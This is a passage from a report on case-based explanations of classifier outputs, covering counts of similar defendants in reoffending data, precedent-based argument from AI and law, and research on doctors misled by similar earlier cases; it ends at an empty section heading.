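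Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) had introduced the four styles in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. They invented the decisions and the explanations. In one scenario, an insurer refuses Sarah its cheapest rate and tells her about Claire, a similar customer who had an accident the following year. In one experiment, 260 people each saw a single style and 65 saw no explanation. The style made almost no difference to whether people thought the decisions were just. In another experiment, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same decision. They rated case-based explanations lower for the fairness of the process and the choice of factors, mainly compared with sensitivity explanations.

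The evidence that people dislike these explanations is modest, and is clearest when people can compare different styles. Dodge cites Keane and Kenny's survey of 1,102 papers on explanation by example, which found that fewer than five had adequate user testing.

It is also unclear whether dislike counts against the explanations. One participant in the 2019 study thought a prediction unfair because the defendant "was compared to only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. That is a good reason to doubt the prediction, and the participant could not have given it without the explanation. An explanation that makes people less happy with poorly supported predictions is useful to a court. The greater danger is that examples convince people even when the output is wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues found this effect in an experiment that Dodge also cites.

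### When the count contradicts the prediction

In 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people shared the label that the model had predicted. Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position: We Can Measure XAI Explanations Better with Templates*, call such explanations self-refuting. In one of their examples the model predicts that a defendant is likely to reoffend, and the explanation reports that 2 of 8 matching people did. In 24% of the test cases the share was between 45% and 55%, which supports neither answer. (The two groups overlap.)

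The contradictions arise because the prediction and the explanation come from different calculations. The regression learns general trends from all 4,222 defendants. It gives the same number of points for a long criminal record whether the defendant is 25 or 65. The count uses only the people who match the defendant on every feature, and they may not follow those trends.

The explanation picks the right people, since all eight have the same five features as the defendant and so get the same probability from the model. The problem is that their outcomes have little effect on that probability, because they are a tiny part of the training data. Leake mentions "twin systems", which look up cases using the same similarity criteria as the model they explain. A twin system wouldn't help, because people who match exactly are similar by any criterion based on these features.

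Dodge regards an explanation of this kind as a lie about how the classifier works. It is certainly misleading as a report of the model's reasoning, since it doesn't reveal, for example, that the original model added points for race. But the count can still be evidence about the defendant. A court clerk could look up the same eight records without using the model, and what happened to those people would be just as relevant to the defendant's risk.

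The contradictions might even be the most useful part of the display for a court deciding whether to believe a prediction. Suppose the count contradicts 10% of the right predictions and 28% of the wrong ones. These figures are invented, but for a model that is right 67% of the time, they mean the count contradicts about 16% of all predictions. The contradicted predictions would then be right only 42% of the time, compared with 72% for the rest. A developer could measure the real figures on the 1,056 test cases.

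Dodge and Burnett also describe a design that could never contradict itself. If 20 of 80 matching people reoffended, it would report those 20 and omit the other 60. They think most people would consider this worse.

### Classifiers that really do count similar cases

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training cases, finds the *k* cases most similar to a new one, and predicts whichever label is most common among them. If such a program had classified Iliana using her ten matches, "6 of 10 reoffended" would accurately describe its calculation. Dodge therefore exempts nearest-neighbour classifiers from the charge of unfaithfulness, though not necessarily from his other objections. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, add that if a classifier keeps making mistakes, its developer can look at the cases it retrieved to see whether it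 is measuring similarity badly.

Dodge thinks the exemption covers few systems. He cites a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a data-science platform, in which nearest-neighbour methods account for at most 3.3%, while 74% of respondents used decision trees or random forests (collections of decision trees). But Chen and Shah point out that decision trees and random forests are also weighted nearest-neighbour methods, with a learned measure of distance. The exemption might therefore cover many more systems, if the explanation uses the model's own weights instead of just counting exact matches.

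Whether neural networks qualify is harder to say. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, compared a network's answer for each test image with the label of the most similar training image. When they measured similarity in the network's final layer, the two agreed for 99.8% of handwritten digits and 88% of small photographs. When they used the first layer, agreement for photographs fell to 33%.

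Even close agreement doesn't show that the neighbours produced the answer. Yadav and Chaudhuri removed the nearest images from the training data and retrained the networks. At most 1% of the answers changed for digits. For photographs, 19% to 23% changed, but removing twenty neighbours had no more effect than removing one, so retraining itself may have caused much of the change.

A drawback of using a nearest-neighbour classifier is that, with two possible labels and a simple majority vote, the count can never contradict the output, so the court no longer has two different calculations to compare. The size of the majority is still useful to the court, since 10 of 10 is better support than 6 of 10.

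Showing the neighbours works best when there are few features, as in the Broward County model. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) argues that it can be impractical when each case has hundreds or thousands of features and nobody knows which matter.

### How much six out of ten can show

Dodge compares case-based explanation to "proof by example", a fallacy, and asks which legal burden of proof it could meet. He concludes that it describes a decision without justifying it. His example is the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". Sutton's answer is a fact about banks, but Dodge says a justification would have to give a reason why it is good for Sutton to rob them.

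This is a demanding sense of "justify", closer to giving permission to act than to giving a reason to believe something. A court that wants to know whether Iliana will reoffend doesn't need proof, and the record of similar people is relevant evidence. Dodge is right that this evidence is weak, and one can calculate how weak it is.

Suppose the ten people are a random sample from a large population with Iliana's features. The 95% Wilson interval gives a range of reoffending rates in that population that are reasonably compatible with the sample. For a share *p* among *n* people, it is

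[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 6 of 10 this gives 57% plus or minus 26 percentage points, or about 31% to 83%.

| People who reoffended | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 25% | 7% to 59% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 93 of 151 | 62% | 54% to 69% |

The second and third rows show almost the same percentage, but only the third gives good reason to think that most such people reoffend. A count that contradicts the prediction, as in the first row, doesn't prove the model wrong. With 2 of 8 reoffending, the true rate could still be above 50%, and the general trends might be a better guide than eight people.

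If every reoffending rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, finding that 6 of 10 identical defendants reoffended makes it about 73% likely that the true rate is above one half. That might satisfy a court that only needs "likely to reoffend" to be more probable than not, but it is far from enough for a stricter standard. More records would narrow the range of plausible rates, but even a court that knew the rate was exactly 60% would be wrong about 4 in 10 of the people it expected to reoffend.

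The interval also assumes that the records are sound. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the Broward County data that most researchers use, and Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a serious mistake in them. To measure reoffending within two years, ProPublica needed people it could follow for two years. It correctly dropped people it had followed for less time who had not reoffended, but mistakenly kept those who had. The reoffending rate in the resulting file was 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. About 29% of the reoffenders should have been excluded. If Iliana's matches came from a file with this fault, and the error affected them in proportion, the count should have been roughly 4 of 8.

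The file records whether a defendant was arrested again, not whether they committed a new crime. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) points out that police arrest some people who have committed no crime, while offences such as tax fraud often go undetected. An identical defendant who "did not reoffend" may have reoffended without being arrested. A careful reader would also compare the count with the base rate, which doctors often fail to do when they reason from similar patients.

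### Who counts as identical?

The first part of Dodge's objection about distance is that the same distance can matter a great deal in one region of the data and not at all in another. A difference of one age band might reverse the prediction for a defendant near the 50% line but make no difference for someone with a very long record. Exact matches are at distance zero, so the problem affects only defendants without one, for whom the program shows the nearest person instead.

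The second part is that the data leave out features that matter, so people who look close together may be far apart. This applies even to exact matches. One participant asked, "is anyone really identical if more things considered"? The five features allow only 200 profiles, so a training set of 4,222 people contains many "identical" defendants, about 21 per profile on average.

This is an instance of the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups at once, the groups have different rates of reoffending, and the data don't settle which rate is hers. The following figures are invented, apart from the count in the first row:

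| Who counts as identical to Iliana | Reoffended | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same five features | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| Same features, ignoring race | 11 of 25 | 44% | 27% to 63% |
| Same five features and no conviction in the past five years | 1 of 4 | 25% | 5% to 70% |
| Same five features and exactly the same age | 3 of 3 | 100% | 44% to 100% |

Every row is a true statement about people like Iliana, and two rows support the opposite prediction. Adding features makes the group more like her but smaller, so the rate becomes less certain. Roth and Tolbert (2025) write in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that a group of people identical to someone in every way would be empty.

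Courts have faced this problem. Greene and colleagues describe *State v. Gordon*, in which one risk tool rated a man as high-risk for another sexual offence and a different tool rated him as average. In *United States v. Shonubi*, a man's sentence depended on the court's estimate of how much heroin he had smuggled through JFK Airport on seven earlier trips. The court could have compared him with all smugglers at that airport, with Nigerian smugglers at any airport, or with smugglers in general, and each group gave a different estimate.

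*On Individual Risk* (2014) describes group frequencies as extremely helpful in practice but questions whether they measure an individual's own risk. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises the same doubt about risk scores, arguing that their defenders infer a probability for one member of a group from a fact about the whole group, without justifying the inference.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem is easier to solve for someone who makes many predictions. Suppose two models fit the data equally well but often disagree by a wide margin. The forecaster can split the people they disagree about into two groups, according to which model gives the higher risk, and check the outcomes in the larger group. At least one model must be substantially wrong about that group on average, and correcting it makes it more accurate. Repeating this leaves two models that rarely disagree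 by much. In one of their examples, the procedure needs roughly 34,000 cases, eight times as many as Dodge and colleagues had for training.

This helps a court that wants a good policy for thousands of defendants, but it doesn't establish which row of the table gives Iliana's own risk. A court shown only one count can't see that someone had to choose a row. Greene and colleagues propose that developers document the reasonable choices they could have made and calculate how much each person's score varies across them. A court that saw all four rows would better understand how little the first one establishes about Iliana's risk.

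Showing more rows makes Dodge's last objection, about access to the training data, more pressing. A count reveals less than a full record like Claire's, but if all three people in a group reoffended, anyone who knows that a neighbour is one of the three learns that she reoffended. Leake agrees that privacy needs more research, but notes that other kinds of explanation can leak information too. The objection doesn't weaken a count as evidence if a court can lawfully see it. But if the developer keeps the records secret, the court can't check who the ten people were, what "identical" meant, or whether six of them really reoffended.

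## Explaining a classifier's decision with precedents, as a lawyer would

A count of identical defendants includes only people who match on every feature. Lawyers seldom find a precedent that matches their client's case exactly, so they often argue about whether the differences matter. Researchers in AI and law have adapted this kind of argument to explain the outputs of machine-learning models.

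### Programs that argued trade-secret cases

This research goes back to HYPO, a program that Rissland and Ashley built in the 1980s to argue about American trade-secret law. In a typical dispute, a company accuses a competitor of misusing its secret. No clear rule decides such disputes, so the court has to weigh considerations on both sides. HYPO could cite a precedent for one side, then distinguish it for the other by pointing out a relevant difference from the new case. It could also cite a counterexample, a precedent with the opposite outcome.

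Aleven's later program CATO described each case as a set of factors, which are typical facts that each favour one side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists thirteen factors for each side. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant bribed an employee, and the defendant's case is stronger if anyone could reverse-engineer the product.

CATO built its arguments in three steps. One side cites the precedent that shares the most factors with the new case. The other side distinguishes that precedent from the new case or cites a counterexample. The first side then answers, often by playing down the difference. Suppose the defendant in the precedent deceived the plaintiff, while the defendant in the new case bribed an employee. The plaintiff can reply that both are improper ways to obtain a secret.

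CATO allowed this reply because its factors formed a hierarchy, with bribery and deception both under "improper means". One factor could replace or cancel another only if the two shared an ancestor.

### When a precedent forces a result

HYPO and CATO could argue for either side, as a lawyer can. In the philosopher John Horty's theory of precedential constraint, a court must follow a past decision for one side if the new case is at least as strong for that side.

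Let P be the set of factors that favoured the winner in the precedent, and C the set of factors that counted against the winner. Let P′ and C′ be the corresponding sets in the new case. The precedent forces the same result exactly when

P ⊆ P′ and C′ ⊆ C

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. So the new case must have every factor that helped the winner in the precedent, and no factor against the winner that the precedent lacked.

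Suppose a lender considers five factors. A steady job, savings and a guarantor favour approval, while high debt and a missed payment count against it. The lender has decided two applications and has two new ones:

| Applicant | For approval | Against approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | steady job, savings | high debt | approved |
| Ben | savings | missed payment | declined |
| Maya | steady job, savings, guarantor | high debt | new |
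| Omar | steady job, guarantor | missed payment | new |

Ann's case forces the lender to approve Maya, because Maya has everything that favoured Ann, plus a guarantor, and nothing new against her. It doesn't force the lender to approve Omar, who has no savings and missed a payment. Either difference is enough to distinguish his case from Ann's. Ben's case doesn't force the lender to decline Omar either, because Omar has a steady job and a guarantor and Ben had neither. The lender can therefore approve or decline Omar.

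Someone has to specify which side savings favour, but the condition needs no weight for how much they matter. Without weights, it gives no answer in many cases. Similarly, for features with a range of values, such as the amount of debt, the new case must be at least as favourable as the precedent on every one.

### Arguing for the classifier's output

In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma (2022) apply this theory to machine learning. They treat the training data as the case base and the model's output as the decision to defend. The method doesn't require access to the model itself, so it also works for models that a company keeps secret.

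Suppose a classifier predicts "approve" for Omar. The explanation takes the form of a game between a proponent and an opponent of this output:

1. The proponent cites a best precedent with the same outcome. A precedent is best if no other has only some of its relevant differences from the new case. Here it is Ann's case.
2. The opponent objects that Omar has no savings and that he missed a payment. The opponent can also cite Ben as a counterexample.
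3. The proponent replies that Omar's guarantor makes up for his lack of savings, and that a missed payment is no worse than Ann's high debt, which Omar doesn't have.
4. To answer the counterexample, the proponent rewrites Ann's case in line with these replies, putting a guarantor in place of her savings and a missed payment in place of her debt. The rewritten case forces approval for Omar.

The explanation is a winning strategy for the proponent, meaning a reply to everything the opponent could say. But the rewritten case in step 4, an applicant with a steady job, a guarantor and a missed payment, is just Omar's own case with the predicted answer filled in. Ann's case supports the prediction only if the replies in step 3 are good.

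Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that the method doesn't show how the model reached its output, and that the explanation can "fully deviate from the way the prediction model works". Step 2 of the argument from expert practice, that the explanation shows the system's own reasoning, is therefore false for this method by design. The user gets a list of assumptions under which the output would follow from past cases. Like the count of identical defendants, this list could still be evidence about whether the output is right.

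Judging the assumptions takes knowledge that the method doesn't provide. Bench-Capon illustrates this with Prakken and Ratsma's own trade-secret example, in which the new case involves bribery and the precedent involved deception. The proponent can reply that bribery is just as improper, or that the information in the precedent was obtainable elsewhere, which made that plaintiff's case weaker in another way. The first reply makes sense to a lawyer and the second concerns an unrelated matter, but the diagram shows both without indicating which succeeds, so the user has to judge. An experienced loan officer could probably say whether a guarantor makes up for a lack of savings, but a manager who has never worked in lending would have to guess.

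Bench-Capon adds that someone explaining a decided case doesn't have to assess how persuasive a reply is, because the outcome shows whether it succeeded. This is reasonable for a court case, since the court had the power to settle the argument. A classifier doesn't have that power, so we can infer from its output that the guarantor makes up for the savings only if we assume the output is right.

### The argument for the opposite output

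If the classifier had predicted "decline" for Omar, the proponent would have cited Ben, another applicant with a missed payment, whom the lender declined. The opponent would have objected that Omar has a steady job and a guarantor. The proponent could then have replied that these are no better than the savings Ben had. Replacing Ben's savings with a steady job and a guarantor again produces Omar's case, but with the opposite answer.

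Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent always has a winning strategy if some precedent has the predicted outcome and shares with the new case at least one factor in favour of it, and if every objection has a permitted reply. The proof covers even outputs that contradict a precedent with no relevant differences from the new case. The proponent then simply asserts that the differences between the new case and the cited one don't matter. Prakken and Ratsma admit that this justification is weak, but point out that the user at least learns of the conflict with past cases.

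If the method can defend every output, it succeeds as often when the output is wrong as when it is right. A successful defence then has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so the deployer can't use it to judge whether the output is right.

Prakken and Ratsma's explanation method never disagrees with the classifier's prediction. They use this guarantee to answer Rudin, who worried that a separate explanatory model would sometimes disagree with a correct prediction and mislead the user. The guarantee removes that problem, but it also means the method can't expose a wrong prediction by disagreeing with it.

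Under a stricter version of the method, the proponent could lose the argument. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2022), in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, point out that the experiments permitted every reply. If the lender ruled that nothing makes up for a missed payment, the proponent could no longer use Ann's case to defend approving Omar. Someone who knows lending would have to write such rules, and someone would have to measure whether they block wrong outputs more often than right ones. Van Woerkom and colleagues also warn that a justification can easily become a rationalization if the rules don't reflect the model's real reasons.

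The comparison with lawyers is quite accurate here, but it doesn't help the argument from expert practice. A good advocate can usually find an argument for whichever client hires her, so her having one is little reason to think the client should win. Courts deal with this by also hearing an opposing lawyer and leaving the verdict to a judge. The explanation game has an opponent too, but the proof guarantees that the opponent loses.

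### How the explanations differed when the classifier was wrong

Prakken and Ratsma call a win trivial if the cited precedent has no relevant differences from the new case, as with Ann and Maya. Despite the name, a trivial win gives the output the strongest support the method can offer, because the precedent forces that output.

The method was tested on 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms (edible or poisonous), 7,032 customers of a telecom company (stayed or cancelled) and 500 applicants to a master's programme (admitted or refused). To work out which outcome each feature favours, a program calculated the feature's correlation with the outcomes in the data.

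In the full data sets, the correct outcome had a trivial win for 99.8% of mushrooms, 91.5% of customers and 92% of applicants, so the exchange of objections and replies, the part most like a lawyer's work, was seldom needed. Cases also had many equally good precedents, on average 82 per mushroom, 77 per customer and 106 per applicant, so the choice of which one to show was largely arbitrary. Van Woerkom and colleagues reduced these averages to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6 by preferring precedents with the fewest relevant differences and, among those, the ones that shared the most features with the new case.

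Prakken and Ratsma then explained the predictions of actual classifiers. They left out the mushroom data because several classifiers made no mistakes on it. The table shows how often the win was trivial. For comparison, the last column shows the results when they replaced each person's true outcome with the opposite one.

| | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Likelihood ratio | True outcomes reversed |
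|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 customers | 75.6% | 59.3% | 1.27 | 15.8% |
| All 7,032 customers | 96.9% | 93.5% | 1.04 | 51.6% |
| 500 applicants | 95.1% | 68.8% | 1.38 | 20.2% |

For the applicants, the kind of win is some evidence of whether the classifier is right. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a ratio of 1.38 means that a trivial win should raise a reader's confidence in the output to about 93%. A non-trivial win, where no precedent forces the output, is the more useful signal because it should lower that confidence to about 59%. These figures are rough because the classifier made few mistakes on these 500 people. For the full set of customers, a trivial win should barely change a reader's confidence.

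In the last column, past cases supported the classifiers' real mistakes far more often than they supported reversed outcomes. This is probably because classifiers tend to be wrong about unusual people, such as a customer who looks just like those who stayed but then leaves. The similar customers who misled the classifier are also the ones the explanation would cite. The precedents therefore don't give a deployer an independent check on the output, since both come from the same data.

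The 51.6% also means that, for about half of the customers, there were precedents that forced the wrong answer. The best classifier was less accurate when a customer's precedents conflicted, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.72, compared with 0.89 when they agreed. The rules of the game don't require the display to show precedents for both outcomes, though Prakken and Ratsma suggest adding some. That would probably help a deployer more than another reply from the proponent. They did not test any of the explanations on users.

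### Precedents that contradict each other

A case base is inconsistent if one case is at least as strong for an outcome as another but received the opposite outcome. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, measured this in six data sets. They report the share of cases that one would have to delete to remove every contradiction:

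| Data set | Cases | Share to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Online payments (fraud or not) | 6,000 | 0% |
| Applicants to a master's programme | 500 | 3.2% |
| Telecom customers | 7,032 | 8.4% |
| Medical appointments (kept or missed) | 6,000 | 14.9% |
| US Supreme Court decisions | 6,000 | 16.8% |
| COMPAS data on reoffending | 6,000 | 21.1% |

By this measure, the Supreme Court's decisions were slightly less consistent than patients' attendance at appointments. The recorded features may leave out whatever distinguished the cases, so this doesn't show that the justices contradicted themselves that often.

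Peters and colleagues prefer not to delete cases. They give each precedent a score for what they call its authoritativeness, and use the score in choosing which precedent to cite. The simplest version is

authoritativeness = agreeing cases / (agreeing cases + disagreeing cases)

A precedent's score is based only on cases at least as strong for its outcome as the precedent itself. Cases that received the same outcome, including the precedent, agree with it, and those that received the opposite outcome disagree. The score is the share of these cases that agree, so three agreeing cases and one disagreeing case give 0.75. The recommended version also takes into account the share of the whole case base that agrees, so a precedent with few agreeing cases scores lower.

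The recommended score almost eliminated inconsistent forcings, in which a precedent forces one outcome for a case that received the other. The number fell from 492,176 to 0 in the COMPAS data and from 62,600 to 16 in the Supreme Court data. But the records still contain the same cases with the same outcomes, and the method has only become better at choosing precedents that those cases don't contradict. A court would learn more from the score itself. A score of 0.75 based on four people is a frequency, like the count of people identical to Iliana, and is just as uncertain when the numbers are small.

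Peters and colleagues also tried building the case base from the classifier's own earlier outputs, for when the original data are unavailable. They trained a classifier on half of the telecom customers, achieving 77% accuracy, and used its predictions for the other half as precedents. The explanations scored about as well as before on their measures. The case base contained fewer contradictions, apparently because the classifier had given exceptional customers the same outcome as similar customers.

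Precedents taken from the classifier's own earlier decisions are closer to what it has learned, which may be an advantage for someone who wants to understand the classifier. But they are almost worthless to someone who wants to know whether an output is true. If the classifier is systematically wrong about customers on short contracts, its earlier mistakes would serve as precedents for each new one.

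### Authority and evidence

Unlike a classifier's past decisions, legal precedents can help make later decisions right. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe precedents as past decisions that courts must follow unless the new case differs significantly. Part of the reason is authority, since a lower court generally has to follow a higher court's ruling even if the judge thinks it was mistaken. Another reason is that courts are expected to treat like cases alike. If a court compensated one company for a stolen secret, a second company with a stronger claim can reasonably object to being turned away.

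A training label lacks the authority of a legal precedent. Mislabeling a poisonous mushroom "edible" doesn't make the next mushroom of the same kind safe to eat. The label is only evidence for a prediction, and only to the extent that similar mushrooms are alike in whether they are poisonous. Authority also explains why the number of agreeing cases matters less in law. A single ruling by the highest court can outweigh a hundred contrary decisions by lower courts, but no label has that kind of authority over a hundred others.

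Van Woerkom and colleagues motivate the method by saying that, in courts and machine learning alike, precedent "must be adhered to as closely as possible". This is doubtful for machine learning, because a classifier that reproduces every training label also reproduces the errors and chance exceptions, and so often does worse on new cases. *A Fortiori Case Based Reasoning From Theory to Data* (van Woerkom, 2024) reports a more modest argument, that examples are real evidence because training data typically serve as the gold standard for the model. Developers do use the data in this way, but the data can be wrong, as they were in ProPublica's file on reoffending.

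The analogy with law works better when the labels record decisions rather than outcomes. Suppose the lender's records show whom it approved. If it approved Ann and then declines Maya, whose application is stronger, Maya can complain of unequal treatment, even though no doctrine of precedent binds the lender. If the records instead show who repaid, Ann's repayment is some evidence that Maya will repay, but Maya could not complain of unfairness if that prediction turned out to be wrong. A lender that trains a classifier on past approvals and reads its output as a forecast of repayment is confusing its own decisions with their outcomes.

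The lawyer at the start of this report cited an earlier dispute with nearly the same facts, and she relied on the authority of the court that decided it. An explanation that only copies the form of her argument lacks that authority. This is another reason to reject step 3 of the argument from expert practice, the claim that whatever justifies the expert is also present in the AI system's case.

### Predicting what a court will decide

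Authority and evidence are hardest to separate when a model predicts a court's decision. Bench-Capon mentions a group of systems that do this for cases under the European Convention on Human Rights. If the court usually follows precedent, a binding precedent's authority makes it good evidence of what the court will decide. A law firm that receives such a prediction with a precedent attached can also check that the case exists (which a language model's citation doesn't guarantee), that no later ruling has overturned it, and that it binds the court in question.

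A model can predict a judge's decision well without providing a good legal argument for it. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, model a classifier with three possible outputs: the plaintiff wins, the defendant wins, or either result would be consistent with the precedents. In the third situation, the judge may develop the law in either direction. A model could still predict the result well if, for instance, the judge nearly always finds for defendants, but the defendant's lawyer could not offer that tendency to the judge as a reason to do so again.

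A sound legal argument can also lead to a false prediction. Bench-Capon notes that courts may not respect the formal constraint in practice, and if a court ignores a precedent that should have bound it, a prediction based on that precedent will be false. The firm therefore has to decide whether it wants to know what the court will do or what it ought to do, since the same explanation can support one answer much better than the other.

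When precedents conflict, a lawyer would also ask which court decided each one, and when. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one precedent forces a decision for the plaintiff and another forces a decision for the defendant, and concludes that the facts alone leave the answer uncertain. The authoritativeness score of Peters and colleagues ignores both court and date, though they suggest, as future work, ranking a supreme court's decisions above those of lower courts.

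### Accurate networks that had not learned the rules

A legal decision also has to rest on the right rule, and a model can usually reach the right outcome without having learned that rule. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, showed this by generating artificial cases from known rules, training neural networks on them, and testing the networks on one rule at a time.

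One set of cases concerned an invented benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Bench-Capon had used the same benefit in a similar study in 1993. An applicant must meet six conditions. One is being of pensionable age (60 for women and 65 for men). Another, oddly, is living less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, but at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient.

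Networks trained on 2,400 cases were about 99% accurate on ordinary test cases. Steging and colleagues then tested them on applicants who met every condition, except that some failed the one about age. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 53%. On a similar test of the distance rule, accuracy was 50%, no better than chance.

The problem had not shown up in ordinary cases because ineligible applicants failed about four of the six conditions on average, so a network could reject nearly all of them without considering age or distance. In the 1993 study, four of the conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of cases correctly. More data helped only a little. With 50,000 training cases, the networks reached 99.8% on ordinary cases but only 60% to 67% on the two rules.

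A better choice of training cases helped much more. When each ineligible applicant in a training set of 50,000 failed exactly one condition, the simplest network scored 98.5% on the age rule and 97% on the distance rule.

The researchers also used real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage they have caused, and described each case by ten yes-or-no features. After training on 500 cases, the networks were 98% to 99% accurate on ordinary tests. One legal condition is that the act must be imputable to the person, which roughly means that the person is answerable for it. For cases that failed only this condition, Steging and colleagues report that their largest network wrongly predicted a duty to pay 87.5% of the time. The accuracy they give for the same test implies a lower figure, between about half and three quarters. Either way, the networks had largely failed to learn the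 condition.

Precedents might not reveal such a gap. Suppose a network approves the benefit for a woman of 50 who meets every condition except age. Prakken and Ratsma's method would cite an eligible pensioner, and the opponent would object that the applicant is younger. If every reply is permitted, the proponent could answer that she makes up for this by having less money. The objection would alert a welfare lawyer to the network's mistake, and she would reject the reply because nothing makes up for failing the age requirement. But a reader who didn't know the rule might be satisfied with the reply.

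The distance rule causes a deeper problem because the method assumes that each feature always favours the same side. Living nearby helps the spouse of an in-patient but rules out the spouse of an out-patient. No ranking of distances from better to worse is right for both, so the explanation would misrepresent the rule whichever precedent it cited.

Because the cases were artificial, the experiments don't show how often real systems miss a rule. But they suggest a test that needs neither precedents nor access to the model's internals. A welfare office that knows its own rules could write applications that each fail exactly one condition and count how many the system approves.

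## Doctors who diagnose from similar cases and misjudge probabilities

Step 1 of the argument from expert practice is that experts who reason from similar cases are ordinarily justified. For doctors, this depends on how good the resulting diagnoses are, because a past patient's case lacks the authority of a legal precedent. Psychologists have measured how much similar cases help doctors and how badly they can mislead them.

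### How an earlier case changes the next diagnosis

Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991), in *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, ran three experiments in which general practitioners and residents (doctors in specialist training) diagnosed skin disorders. Some test cases looked like a case the doctors had seen earlier in the experiment, while others had the same diagnosis as an earlier case but looked different. The earlier case helped more when the new one looked like it, so it must have done more than remind the doctors that the disease existed. The questions were multiple choice and always included the right answer, so the doctors never had to think of the disease's name. The effect also appeared when two weeks separated the cases, and it didn't depend on whether the doctors gave a quick first impression or argued for several alternatives first.

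Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, reviews later dermatology experiments in which seeing a similar case beforehand raised accuracy by about 40% for residents and 28–44% for medical students.

In those experiments the similar case had the right diagnosis. Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999), in *Influence of a Single Example on Subsequent Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, studied what happens when it has the wrong one. They taught 41 medical students and 27 residents with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and attached a short description of a patient to each. Half of the residents saw a heart attack ECG described as a 55-year-old banker's, and the other half saw it described as an 80-year-old woman's. Later they all saw the ECG of a 55-year-old banker with a different problem, a block in the heart's electrical pathways. Norman reports that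 the residents' accuracy was 46% when the description didn't match the earlier example and 23% when it did.

A man's job is irrelevant to reading his ECG, but it apparently reminded these residents of the earlier case. They probably didn't notice, and none of them would have given the patient's occupation as a reason. Eva (2004) warns in *What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning* that clinicians can't reliably report when they are matching a patient to earlier ones. So a doctor who defends a diagnosis by citing a past patient may not be giving a faithful explanation either.

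Mamede and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether a recently seen case misleads doctors even when the symptoms really are similar. In Rotterdam, 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases by first impression. Four of these resembled an earlier case but had a different diagnosis. Finally, the residents returned to those four and reanalysed the findings in a structured way. The table gives the average scores out of 4.

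| | Look-alike cases | Other cases | Look-alike cases after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year residents | 2.03 | 1.42 | 2.31 |
| Second-year residents | 1.55 | 2.19 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents did worse on the look-alikes, and they gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often for these cases as for comparable cases that didn't resemble an earlier one. But the first-year residents did better on the look-alikes, and the two groups combined showed no effect. With 18 people in each group, this would be weak evidence on its own.

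Other experiments also found that doctors misdiagnosed cases resembling ones they had recently seen or read about. In a 2010 experiment described in *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia article about a disease. Six hours later, they scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that superficially resembled that disease, compared with 0.70 on cases resembling a disease they had not read about. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria randomly assigned 91 Brazilian residents to practise distinguishing between diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or between diseases that cause jaundice. Residents who hadn't practised on the relevant group of diseases were twice as likely to wrongly repeat an earlier case's diagnosis.

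The Brazilian result suggests that knowing how two diseases differ protects a doctor from being misled when they look alike. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues note that many authors trace diagnostic errors to cognitive biases, but they themselves put knowledge at the centre of diagnostic skill.

However, knowledge may not fully protect specialists from error. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* (1997) reports that about 40% of the errors made by residents, general practitioners and dermatologists were on typical examples of a skin disease, which specialists should find easiest. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) had found a similar pattern, which they thought was consistent with doctors confusing a new case with similar earlier ones. Experts were also poor at predicting which errors their colleagues would make.

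Another result in *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* is more troubling for case-based explanations. Radiologists reported about 50% more abnormal features, on both normal and abnormal X-ray films, when the films came with a medical history that suggested disease. A retrieved case also comes with a diagnosis. A radiologist who compares a new lesion with a known cancer may notice spikes she would otherwise have missed, or see spikes that aren't there. Her inspection of the two images may therefore be less independent of the system's answer than she thinks.

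Similar cases can still help doctors diagnose. In an experiment Eva describes, psychology students learning to read ECGs did best when instructors told them both to trust feelings of similarity and to consider each ECG's specific features. Either instruction alone produced lower accuracy. Norman reports a gain of about 10% in dermatology when medical students began with pattern recognition and then searched systematically. So good practice seems to be to recall a similar case and then check the diagnosis, but a display of similar cases helps only with the first step.

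### What a positive test shows

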